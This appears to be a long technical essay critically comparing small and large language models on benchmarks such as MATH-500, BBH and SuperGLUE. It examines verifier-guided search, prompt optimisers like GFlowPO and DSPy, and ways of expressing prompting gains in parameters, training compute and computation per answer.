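Liu and colleagues tested verifiers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but their score tables don't show which one was used for each Llama result. The main comparison of model sizes used the largest verifier for at least one model. It lists Qwen2.5 7B at 91.0, its score with a 72B verifier, rather than 88.0, its score with a 7B one. A difference in verifiers might also explain why the 3B model has two different scores, but the 1B model has the same score in both tables, so this is only a guess.

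A 32B model also extracted the 1B model's final answers, because the 1B model sometimes failed to mark them in the required way. If the search used the largest verifier, the "1B model" result came from three models with a total of 105 billion parameters.

Even a 7B verifier needs hardware that could run other 7B models, so those models are a relevant comparison for the 3B Llama with search. The Qwen team built its 7B verifier from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which scores 79.8 on MATH-500 with a single attempt, higher than either score for the 3B Llama with search. The 3B Llama with search looks better on AIME24, where it solves nine problems and Qwen2.5-Math 7B solves only four.

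The paper's comparison of computation appears to leave the verifier out. It gives 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations for the 3B model's answers and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model's, so the search looks cheaper. At two operations per parameter per token, the first figure corresponds to about 51 million tokens from the 3B model alone. This is roughly 100,000 per problem, or 256 solutions of 400 tokens each, which is plausible for this test. A 7B verifier that read every token once would add

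$$2 \times 7\times10^{9} \times 51\times10^{6} \approx 7.1\times10^{17}$$

operations. The search would then take 2.4 times as much computation as the 405B model's single attempt. With a 72B verifier it would take about 18 times as much.

Verifiers can use much less computation than this. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), checking 32 solutions takes only 2% as much computation as writing them. *HSRM* (2026) describes a verifier with about 3,500 times fewer parameters than Qwen's 7B one, which saves computation by reading internal states that the generating model has already computed. On GSM8K it matched the 7B verifier, but only for the larger generating models, so it helps the smallest ones less. Researchers have also begun to count the verifier's computation, as in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), which pairs the same 3B Llama with a 7B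 verifier and includes the verifier's parameters in its estimate.

### The same search on larger models

Liu and colleagues ran their search on Qwen2.5 models of up to 72B, which comes close to a matched comparison, but they didn't run it on the 405B model.

| Model (MATH-500) | One attempt | Majority vote | Verifier-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
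| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The 72B model rises from 83.8 to 91.8 and stays ahead of every smaller model, but it gains much less than they do. Its lead over the 0.5B model shrinks from 52 points to 15, and its lead over the 7B model shrinks from seven points to less than one point (four problems). Part of the reason must be that a strong verifier supplies some of the ability the small models lack. The test may also be too easy to separate the best models, since the 14B and 32B versions also score about 91.

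The 405B model would probably gain from the search as well. It scores only 4.2 points below the 3B model's 75.6, and a majority vote alone added 3.4 points to the score of Qwen2.5 72B, which was already stronger. The 405B model also scores low for a large model on this test. Qwen2.5 7B beats it by five points with a single attempt, so differences in training can outweigh a 58-fold difference in size.

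### More samples or 14 times the parameters

Snell and colleagues compared two ways a developer could use a fixed amount of computation. The developer could train a model with about 14 times as many parameters and take one answer from it, or keep the small model and use the difference for extra attempts. They ran the comparison on the same 500 mathematics problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2, which they had trained further to check solutions and revise its own answers.

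The amount the small model can spend depends on how heavily people will use it. If a model M times larger generates R tokens in use for every token of pretraining, the small model can multiply its computation per answer by

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

before the totals are equal. For M = 14, this is about 258 when R is 0.16, 63 when R is 0.79, and only 16 when R is 22. A rarely used model saves so much on training that it can afford hundreds of attempts per question. A popular one can't, because the extra cost comes back with every question.

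Snell and colleagues ranked the questions' difficulty by how often the small model solved them. The small model generally did better than the large one on easy and medium questions, or when R was low, while the large model did better on hard questions, or when R was high. On the hardest fifth, no search method made much progress at any budget.

On easy questions, beam search got worse as the search budget grew, apparently because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the verifier. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

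This test is fairer than a comparison with a single attempt by a large model that ignores compute, because it counts the compute used for the small model's samples. It still favours the small model, because the formula leaves out the compute needed to run the verifier and to estimate difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues took 2,048 samples per question. The large model also had no vote or verifier, so the result shows which option needs less compute for a given accuracy, not which model is better with the same method.

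### Comparisons from December 2025 and April 2026

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) applies the same methods to both large and small models. The table shows majority votes over eight samples. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and R1-Distill 32B is a model that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its much larger R1.

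| Model | AIME24 | AIME25, part I | AIME25, part II | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 90.0 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 69.2 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 80.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 83.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 74.2 |

Qwen3 32B solves 51 of the 60 AIME problems and R1 solves 49, so they are level in mathematics. R1 is five points ahead on the science questions, which depend more on stored knowledge. R1-Distill 32B trails R1 on all four tests, even though it was trained on R1's outputs. Since both 32B models are the same size and were sampled the same number of times, Qwen3's better results must come from its training. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the difference in computation between it and the 32B models is much smaller than the difference in total parameters.

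Agarwal and colleagues found that beam search didn't help and that the best strategy didn't depend on difficulty. Their beam search had no verifier, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict the two earlier studies. It kept the partial solutions to which the model assigned the highest probability, and Wang and colleagues had already found such probabilities uninformative.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) divided questions into those a model gets right at once, those where extra samples help and those it can't solve with any number of samples. They trained a small classifier to predict how many samples a question needs from its features. With an average of 2.6 samples, Qwen2.5 7B scored 55.4% on MATH problems, ahead of the 51.8% that the 671B DeepSeek-V3 scored with one. With the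 same average, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.5%. The small model's lead again disappears when both models get the same number of samples on average, though two points is weak evidence of a difference when the whole dataset has only 200 questions. The scores are also oddly low, given that Liu and colleagues measured 76.8% for a single answer from Qwen2.5 7B on MATH-500, which includes harder problems than Zhai and colleagues used.

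### Where sampling can replace parameters

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has probability p = 0.01 of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in k = 256 attempts is 92%. A majority vote would almost certainly miss the right answer, because it would appear only about two or three times, but a perfect verifier would find it. If p is zero, neither more attempts nor a verifier will help.

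In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) used pass@k to study how large a model should be if its developer plans to sample from it repeatedly. They gave every model the same amount of computation for training and for answering each question, so a 37M model could train on far more text than a 901M model and make about 27 attempts for each one the larger model made. Small models with long training scored higher on all eight tasks. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a 37M model scored 57.9%, while the best conventionally trained model, with 901M parameters, scored 18.4%.

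These models are all tiny, and on five of the eight tasks the highest score was below 10%. A more important limit is that pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect checker. That assumption is realistic for programs with thorough tests and for proofs that software can check. In such cases a small model that succeeds occasionally can replace a larger one, as long as the extra attempts cost less than running the larger model.

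Most of the benchmarks on which GPT-J matched GPT-3 have no such checker. RTE has only two answers, so a few samples will often include the right one, but recognising it is as hard as answering the question. On Natural Questions, GPT-J could generate names for the dog in *Tom and Jerry* until one was "Spike", but only a verifier that already had the answer could pick it out.

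## Automatic prompt search on recent small models

A prompt optimiser is a program that has a language model propose prompts, scores each one on labelled examples, and keeps and revises the best. Arora and colleagues designed Ask Me Anything's prompts by hand, and most of GPT-J's wins depended on that work, so automating it could make small models much more useful. In one test on six reasoning tasks, an 8B model with a prompt found by search almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with an ordinary prompt. When GPT-4.1 also had a prompt from the same kind of search, it led by seven points.

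### How GFlowPO finds a prompt

The optimiser in that test comes from Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*. It involves two models. The target model does the task, and a prompt writer, which can be just as small, proposes instructions for it. The search goes as follows:

1. Show the writer five solved examples and ask what instruction would lead someone to give those answers. Collect 400 suggestions.
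2. Have the target model answer all the training examples with each suggested prompt, and store every prompt with its number of correct answers.
3. Train the writer to suggest high-scoring prompts more often, using a mixture of new prompts and stored ones.
4. Add three earlier prompts to the writer's input: one from the five best so far and two at random from the store.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 200 rounds, and keep the best prompt.

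Scoring is the slow part, because the target model has to answer every training example for each new prompt. Storing the scores lets the writer learn from the same prompt several times without rerunning the target model.

In step 3, each prompt z has a reward

$$R(z) = \bigl(\varepsilon + \text{number correct}\bigr) \times p_{\text{ref}}(z),$$

where ε is a small constant and p_ref(z) is the probability that an untrained copy of the writer gives to the prompt. The second factor keeps the search from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well. Training then minimises

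$$\bigl(\log Z + \log p(z) - \log R(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where p(z) is the writer's current probability for the prompt and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If this reaches zero for every prompt, p(z) equals R(z)/Z. Suppose two prompts are equally natural, and one gets 40 of 50 examples right and the other 20. The trained writer should then suggest the first twice as often, but it still suggests the second sometimes, which leaves room to discover something better than either.

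Cho and colleagues tested the parts separately on ten tasks in which a model has to infer a rule from examples. An untrained prompt-writing model that saw no earlier prompts reached 69.9%. Showing it earlier prompts raised the score to 74.4%, and training it as well raised the score to 80.2%.

The gain over few-shot prompting is smaller on familiar benchmarks. On RTE, Google's Gemma 7B scored 64.0 with a hand-written prompt, 79.8 with demonstrations and 82.0 after the search, and the last two scores each varied by more than two points between runs. The gain was much larger on SST-2, from 66.2 with demonstrations to 93.0 after the search, but the few-shot score varied by 14 points. On the other five classification datasets, the model averaged 60.4 with a hand-written prompt, 71.6 with demonstrations and 75.8 after the search.

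The optimiser's winning prompts on these tasks partly reproduce few-shot prompting, which helps explain why demonstrations do so well. The best prompt for RTE begins with two clumsy instructions, followed by solved examples, the last of which is cut off, apparently because the prompt reached the length limit.

### The same optimisers on Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. Cho and colleagues ran three optimisers on it with Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, and GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published. The table gives averages over the six tasks they ran on both models.

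| Prompt | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | – | 71.2 | – |
| StablePrompt | 62.9 | 72.3 | 9.4 |
| GEPA | 65.0 | 76.8 | 11.8 |
| GFlowPO | 70.3 | 77.5 | 7.2 |

After the search, Qwen3 8B scores 70.3, almost level with the 71.2 that GPT-4.1 scores with a hand-written prompt. When both models use GFlowPO, GPT-4.1 leads by 7.2 points. That gap is almost three times its standard error if each task has 100 test items, as in the main BBH experiment.

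The choice of optimiser also matters more for the small model. GPT-4.1 does about equally well with GEPA and GFlowPO, whereas Qwen3 8B scores five points lower with GEPA than with GFlowPO. A test with GEPA alone would have made the small model look much further behind.

This is close to a matched comparison, but it has no score for Qwen3 8B with a hand-written prompt, so it can't show whether the search narrowed or widened the gap. Cho and colleagues also picked the six tasks because GPT-4.1 had room to improve on them. That choice makes a gain for GPT-4.1 more likely, but it also means the small model was compared with GPT-4.1 on tasks where GPT-4.1 was relatively weak.

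### Searching for demonstrations

DSPy, a widely used programming framework for language models, includes an optimiser that looks for good demonstrations instead of new instructions. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, tested this optimiser on seven models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to label a user's question as law, finance or healthcare, or reject it as unsafe or off-topic.

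The optimiser first runs the model on 30 labelled questions and saves those the model answers correctly as possible demonstrations. It then tries several sets of up to six demonstrations and returns the set that scores best on held-out questions. Šléher and colleagues also used GEPA, an evolutionary search, to revise the resulting prompt, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the teacher.

Their score is the harmonic mean of a, the accuracy on questions the model should accept, and b, the accuracy on those it should reject:

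$$\text{score} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model can't do well on this measure by rejecting everything. IBM's Granite 4 Tiny, for example, correctly rejected 99.8% of the unsuitable questions but labelled only 37.3% of the suitable ones correctly, so it scored 54.3.

| Model | Hand-written prompt | DSPy format, no demonstrations | DSPy demonstration search | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
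| Gemma 4 E2B (5B) | 93.8 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 93.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.6 | 80.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 78.0 | 90.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.4 | 20.2 | 67.8 | 48.9 |
| Granite 4 Tiny (7B) | 54.3 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Average | 81.2 | 76.8 | 84.3 | 81.7 |

Searching for demonstrations gave the best score for four of the seven models, and GEPA for none. Their average gains over a hand-written prompt were three points and half a point, respectively. Large gains occurred only where the hand-written prompt had worked badly, and for Qwen3.5 2B the search lowered the score by 20 points.

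Šléher and colleagues suggest that once the demonstrations have taught a model the answer format, further changes to the wording either have no effect or break that format. The small validation set may matter just as much. GEPA used 30 validation questions, on which a score of 90% has a standard error of more than five percentage points, so an optimiser can easily select the worse of two prompts.

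The search seems to have worked partly by shifting a bias, much as calibration does. With searched demonstrations, Granite labelled 94.9% of suitable questions correctly, up from 37.3%, but its accuracy on questions it should reject fell from 99.8% to 67.2%. Mistral 7B gained 18 points on suitable questions and lost only five on the others.

The best small-model score after the search was Qwen3.5 9B's 95.7, just below the 96.0 that Gemma 3 27B scored with the hand-written prompt. However, the 9B model already scored 94.6 before the search, and the larger models were tested without a search. On this test, the 9B model comes close to the 27B model mostly because of its training.

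### One prompt on models from 8B to 120B

A better prompt can make model size matter less, at least on some tasks. In *PRIME*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the same short prompt and the same longer one. They wrote both prompts by hand rather than finding them through automatic search.

The task is based on a chess puzzle in which N queens must be placed on an N × N board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The model is given a board with one queen missing and must name its column. The short prompt only asks the model to place the final queen. The longer one states the rules, tells the model to check each column against every queen, gives worked examples and fixes the answer format. The table shows four of the seven models.

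| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 24.3 | 83.8 | 59.5 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.5 | 88.2 | 57.7 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.2 | 89.5 | 52.3 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.8 | 96.4 | 38.6 | 91% |

In Xu and colleagues' fit, each doubling of parameters adds 7.8 points with the short prompt and 3.1 with the long prompt. Gemma 3 12B ends up only 1.3 points behind the 27B model.

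Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect. The 120B model started at 57.8, so it could gain at most 42.2 points, and it gained 38.6. Its error rate fell by a larger proportion than that of any smaller model in the table. Whether the prompt helped small models more therefore depends on the measure used, points gained or share of errors removed.

Xu and colleagues also estimate that Gemma 3 12B with the long prompt is equivalent to a 102-billion-parameter model, 8.5 times its size, with the short prompt. This doesn't fit their results, because the 120B model they tested scores only 57.8 with the short prompt, 30 points below the 12B model's 88.2 with the long one. No model they tested reaches 88.2 with the short prompt. A straight line through the seven short-prompt scores reaches it at about 1.2 trillion parameters, 100 times the size of Gemma 3 12B, but that is ten times the size of the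 largest model tested. The data show only that the factor is above ten for this task and this short prompt.

The task is also much easier than it sounds. Since every column must hold exactly one queen, only one column is free. If the first three queens on a 4 × 4 board are in columns 2, 4 and 1, the last must be in column 3, and the diagonals don't matter. The puzzle amounts to finding the missing number in a short list, and random guessing would get about 14% right. A model that scores 24% on this has probably misunderstood the request, and a prompt that explains it should be expected to help a great deal. (The paper attributes 80% of the remaining errors to diagonals, which is hard to reconcile with the task, because every wrong column already contains a queen.)

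The paper's headline result, a rise from 26.8% to 93.8% over 86 algorithmic tasks, comes from the full PRIME system. That system also trains the model, checks each step and votes over several attempts, so the result is weak evidence of what a prompt can do alone.

### Large models that do better when told to be brief

A single fixed prompt can also put large models at a disadvantage. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Large models did better on 48% of the problems, but on 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with 70 billion or more.

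Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models with an instruction to answer briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and the small models' fell by about three points. The effect differed sharply between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, standard prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
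| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The answer format could explain much of the gain from the brief prompt, though Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes because they elaborate too much. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the brief prompt asks for a letter, while the standard prompt ends with only "Answer:" and the scoring program marks a reply wrong if it can't find a letter. On BoolQ, both prompts ask for "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt didn't help the large models catch up.

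The choice of problems also inflates the effect. Hakim selected the 115 problems because large models had failed on them, and some of those failures were surely bad luck with one wording. Any new wording gives the models another chance, so their average would probably rise somewhat regardless of the prompt's content. The two benchmarks on which the large models moved ahead together contain only 24 of the problems.

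Still, the large models could clearly solve many problems that they failed under the standard prompt. Whether the cause is verbosity or the answer format, a score under one prompt can understate the ability of a large model as well as a small one.

### Small models as prompt writers

A small model may not write good prompts for itself. In *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a model reads three example questions without answers, writes a strategy for each, and condenses the strategies into one instruction for the whole task. This takes four model calls, with no scoring or selection. The table compares the resulting instructions with a short task description that ends in a request to reason step by step.

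| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, short description | Llama 3.1 8B, own instruction | Llama 3.1 405B, short description | Llama 3.1 405B, own instruction | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 62.0 | 65.3 | 85.0 | 88.5 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| OpenAI Evals tasks | 33.8 | 37.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 |
| Shift cipher | 0.8 | 2.6 | 44.2 | 61.4 | 43.4 | 58.9 |

The shift cipher replaces each letter of a word with the letter a fixed number of places away in the alphabet, and the model has to recover the word. An instruction to wrap around from A to Z helped the 405B model a lot, but the 8B model could hardly decode anything with or without it, so the gap between the two models grew by 15 points.

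On BBH, the small model did worse partly because it wrote weaker instructions. With instructions from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, the 8B model gained 7.9 points instead of 3.3, while the 405B model gained 4.0 instead of 3.5, so the gap between them shrank from 23 points to 19. Chen and colleagues also found that instructions from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B sometimes lowered other models' scores. However, they think a model's own performance on the task is a better guide than its size to the quality of its prompts.

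Scoring and training can make up for a weak prompt-writing model. In Cho and colleagues' classification tests, four target models averaged 65.0 with hand-written prompts. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, trained to write prompts, raised the average to 77.2. This was about three quarters of the gain from prompt writers with 7 to 11 billion parameters, which reached 80 to 81.

### What a search uses up

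GFlowPO doesn't need a large model to write its prompts, but it does need labelled examples and many answers from the target model. The BBH experiments used 50 labelled examples per task. Scoring the first 400 prompts on all 50 takes 20,000 answers, before the prompt-writing model has learned anything. Each run took about two hours on one Nvidia B200 data-centre chip, and each new task requires a new run. Šléher and colleagues gave GEPA 130 labelled questions and the help of GPT-5.4, a far more capable model than the ones whose prompts it was improving.

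A "small model" result from such a search can therefore depend on a large model, as the results with repeated sampling did. However, the large model that writes the prompts is needed only during the search, whereas a verifier is needed for every new problem. As with PET's training, the effort is worthwhile only for someone with many similar items to process.

Prompt search also needs labeled examples, which weakens the case for using it instead of training. PET needed only 32 labeled examples per task, about as many as DSPy's search and fewer than GEPA or the BBH experiments used. In the routing study, WideMLP, a simple text classifier that isn't a language model, scored 87.7. That was higher than three of the seven small models scored after the demonstration search, and WideMLP runs at least a hundred times faster. A prompt does have practical advantages over a trained model, because a person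 can read it, change it when a new category comes up, and go back to the old version if the new one fails.

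## Prompting gains expressed in parameters, compute and cost

With AMA, GPT-J gained 16 points on RTE and seven on COPA. Points on different benchmarks are hard to compare and don't show how much larger a model the better prompt replaced. Researchers therefore convert such gains into parameters, training compute or computation per answer. GPT-J's results look very different in each unit. Whether GPT-J or GPT-3 needs less computation per answer depends on a single assumption about how the computer handles the prompt.

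### Parameter equivalents

The parameter equivalent of a score is the size at which a reference family reaches that score under ordinary prompting. GPT-3 is a convenient reference because Brown and colleagues published few-shot scores for eight sizes. On COPA, GPT-J with AMA scores 84.0, GPT-3 6.7B scores 83.0 and GPT-3 13B scores 86.0. If each doubling of size between those two models adds the same number of points, the equivalent is

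$$6.7 \times \left(\frac{13}{6.7}\right)^{\frac{84.0-83.0}{86.0-83.0}} \approx 8.4 \text{ billion parameters}.$$

The table gives equivalents for GPT-J's scores with three ordinary demonstrations and with AMA.

| Benchmark | GPT-J, 3 demonstrations | Equivalent | GPT-J, AMA | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 25.0 | below 125M | 83.9 | 175B or more |
| RTE | 58.8 | 12B | 75.1 | 175B or more |
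| DROP | 32.3 | 13B | 51.6 | above 175B |
| StoryCloze | 51.0 | below 125M | 87.8 | about 175B |
| Natural Questions | 13.7 | 3.0B | 19.6 | 10B |
| COPA | 77.0 | 1.3B | 84.0 | 8.4B |
| BoolQ | 66.5 | 1.7B | 67.2 | 1.9B |
| MultiRC | 60.8 | 0.55B | 63.8 | 0.73B |
| ReCoRD | 75.6 | 0.28B | 74.4 | 0.24B |

With AMA, GPT-J's equivalent GPT-3 size ranges from 240 million to more than 175 billion parameters depending on the task, so better prompts don't replace a fixed number of parameters. AMA multiplies the equivalent size by 6.5 on COPA and by about 15 on RTE, hardly changes it on BoolQ, and slightly lowers it on ReCoRD. With the first prompt, GPT-J did no better than guessing on CB and StoryCloze and scored below even the smallest GPT-3, so the enormous factor there mostly reflects how badly that prompt worked.

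Averaged over SuperGLUE, GPT-J with AMA scores 73.4, between 70.9 for GPT-3 13B and 77.3 for the 175B model. That corresponds to about 35 billion parameters, or six times GPT-J's size. However, OpenAI had no model between 13B and 175B, so this estimate relies on a straight line across a 13-fold gap in size. The factor could also be 1 or 15 on a single task, so the average is of little use to someone who has only one.

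Small differences in score can change a parameter equivalent a lot. GPT-3's BoolQ scores at 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B are within 0.3 points of each other, so three more points on BoolQ would have made GPT-J equivalent to anything from 2.7B to 13B. On WiC, the 350M model scores 55.0 and the 175B model 55.3. AMA's 61.0 has no parameter equivalent, because nothing suggests that any GPT-3 model would reach it with the ordinary prompt. Fitting a curve doesn't solve this. PRIME's 8.5-fold estimate came from a fitted curve, and it contradicted the scores of the models it was based on.

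Differences in scoring make these estimates even less reliable. On BoolQ, GPT-J had to write its answer, while OpenAI may have used label scoring, so the estimate of GPT-J's equivalent size may be too low. On MultiRC, the OPT team couldn't reproduce GPT-3's scores even with OpenAI's own model. On ReCoRD, Arora and colleagues used label scoring, as OpenAI did, but the result is still suspicious. GPT-3 6.7B scores 88.6 without any demonstrations, 13 points more than GPT-J with three. GPT-J performs like a typical 6B model on other tests, so the gap is more likely to come from a difference in the evaluation than from GPT-J being as weak as a model with 240 million parameters.

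The number of parameters a prompt seems to replace also depends on which model family is used as the reference. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested DeBERTa, a family of masked language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using few-shot prompts. DeBERTa's scores rose more steeply with size than GPT-3's on most SuperGLUE tasks. On those tasks, a ten-point gain from prompting would therefore correspond to a smaller factor in size if DeBERTa were the reference.

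### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and the same kind of model would need compute C′ to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is then

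$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They looked in published results for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, and took the ratio of training compute as a lower bound. Where no such pair existed, they sometimes assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In one mathematics test, for example, 200 times more compute raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of training the verifier raised it by eight. That gives a gain of

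$$200^{8/20} \approx 8.$$

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The table shows some of them with their costs.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 on SuperGLUE, less elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
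| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT's training on human feedback | over 130 on some language benchmarks, none on many | 0.31% | unchanged |

Toolformer is a version of GPT-J trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 175B on several benchmarks but didn't improve much at translation, even though a translation system was among its tools. With the verifier, a 6B model given 100 attempts beat a 175B model trained on the same word problems. Each answer took 200 times as much compute as a single answer from the 6B model, or about seven times as much as one from the 175B model. The technique therefore saves training compute but uses more compute for every answer.

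AMA's own gain depends on the starting point. On COPA, its score matches that of a GPT-3 model with 8.4 billion parameters. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, so a model of that size would have taken

$$6 \times 8.4\times10^{9} \times 300\times10^{9} \approx 1.5\times10^{22}$$

operations, almost exactly what EleutherAI spent on GPT-J. By that reckoning, AMA gains nothing on COPA and merely brings GPT-J up to the level of a GPT-3 model with the same training compute. Compared with GPT-J's score before AMA, which matches the 1.3B GPT-3, the gain is 6.5. The definition calls for models of one family partly to avoid this kind of ambiguity, and Davidson and colleagues warn that two of their 13 estimates mix families.

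Davidson and colleagues estimate that few-shot prompting can replace at least a 26-fold increase in parameters, because GPT-3 6.7B with demonstrations averages 63.6 on SuperGLUE, while the 175B model without them averages 58.2. This bound depends on one flawed score, the 175B model's zero on WiC, where guessing would have earned 50. Without WiC, the 175B model leads by 66.6 to 65.1. The 13B model with demonstrations still beats it, with 69.2, so the bound falls to about 13.

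A technique that helps only a little can also show a high gain if extra compute barely improves the benchmark score. On WiC, almost any improvement over GPT-3 would count as a gain of several hundredfold or more. The straight-line method produced a gain of 1,200,000 for one combination of extra training and majority voting on competition mathematics. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high. They also think the estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting is too high because Google trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size. They found smaller gains with data from newer models.

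Combining two techniques probably doesn't multiply their gains. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but had too little data to check. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is also worth less than five times the training compute, which tends to improve a model at nearly everything.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) refines this measure by replacing the single number with a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If a method helps large models more, its gain will seem to grow over the years simply because people apply it to larger models. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, helped only models of about 100 billion parameters or more when it was new. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured gains by experiment instead of collecting them from other papers, but it used a version of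 GPT-2 with only about 165 million parameters.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much models gain from training to reason at length. It fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's models to their training compute, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Across the models and benchmarks studied, most estimates were between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

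Data on Anthropic's Claude models suggest that the reasoning training and the longer answers contribute about equally, so each might be worth a factor of three. The longer answers are expensive: thinking at length multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times. Some tasks, including creative writing and guessing where someone took a photograph, showed hardly any gain. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on.

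### Computation per answer

A user who downloads a trained model needs compute only to run it. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, GPT-J can process about 29 tokens with the compute GPT-3 needs for one, though AMA's extra calls use up part of that saving.

On RTE, AMA runs five chains of two calls each. If each call uses roughly 250 tokens, including the demonstrations and GPT-J's output, the ten calls use about 2,500 tokens. GPT-3 needs only one call, but its prompt has 32 demonstrations. The RTE item about the top quark is about 60 tokens long. At that length, the 32 demonstrations and the test item would take about 1,980 tokens, just within GPT-3's limit.

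$$\text{GPT-J: } 2 \times 6\times10^{9} \times 2{,}500 = 3.0\times10^{13}$$

$$\text{GPT-3: } 2 \times 175\times10^{9} \times 1{,}980 \approx 6.9\times10^{14}$$

GPT-3 needs 23 times as much computation. But the demonstrations make up 97% of its prompt, and if they are the same for every item, the computer can process them once and store the result. GPT-3 then processes only the 60 new tokens for each item. AMA's demonstrations also stay the same throughout a task, so the computer can do the same for GPT-J, which leaves perhaps 100 new tokens per chain.

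| Stored demonstrations | GPT-J, ten calls | GPT-3, one call | GPT-3's cost relative to GPT-J's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 6.9 × 10¹⁴ | 23 times |
| GPT-3 only | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 0.7 times |
| Both | 6.0 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 3.5 times |

The saving is 23-fold, 3.5-fold or negative, depending on what the computer stores. The last row is the fairest comparison for someone with thousands of similar items. The first row applies to a single question, or to OpenAI's tests on most SuperGLUE tasks, which used new demonstrations for each item.

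Storing demonstrations takes memory, which the rule of two operations leaves out. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and stores two rows of that width per layer for every token. At two bytes per number, 1,920 tokens take up about 9 GB. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 GB, compared with 12 GB for GPT-J's. For many users, memory matters more than the number of operations, because GPT-J fits on a single good graphics card, while GPT-3 would need several data-centre chips. AMA may still be slower than the operation counts suggest, since GPT-J has to generate the question before it can answer it.

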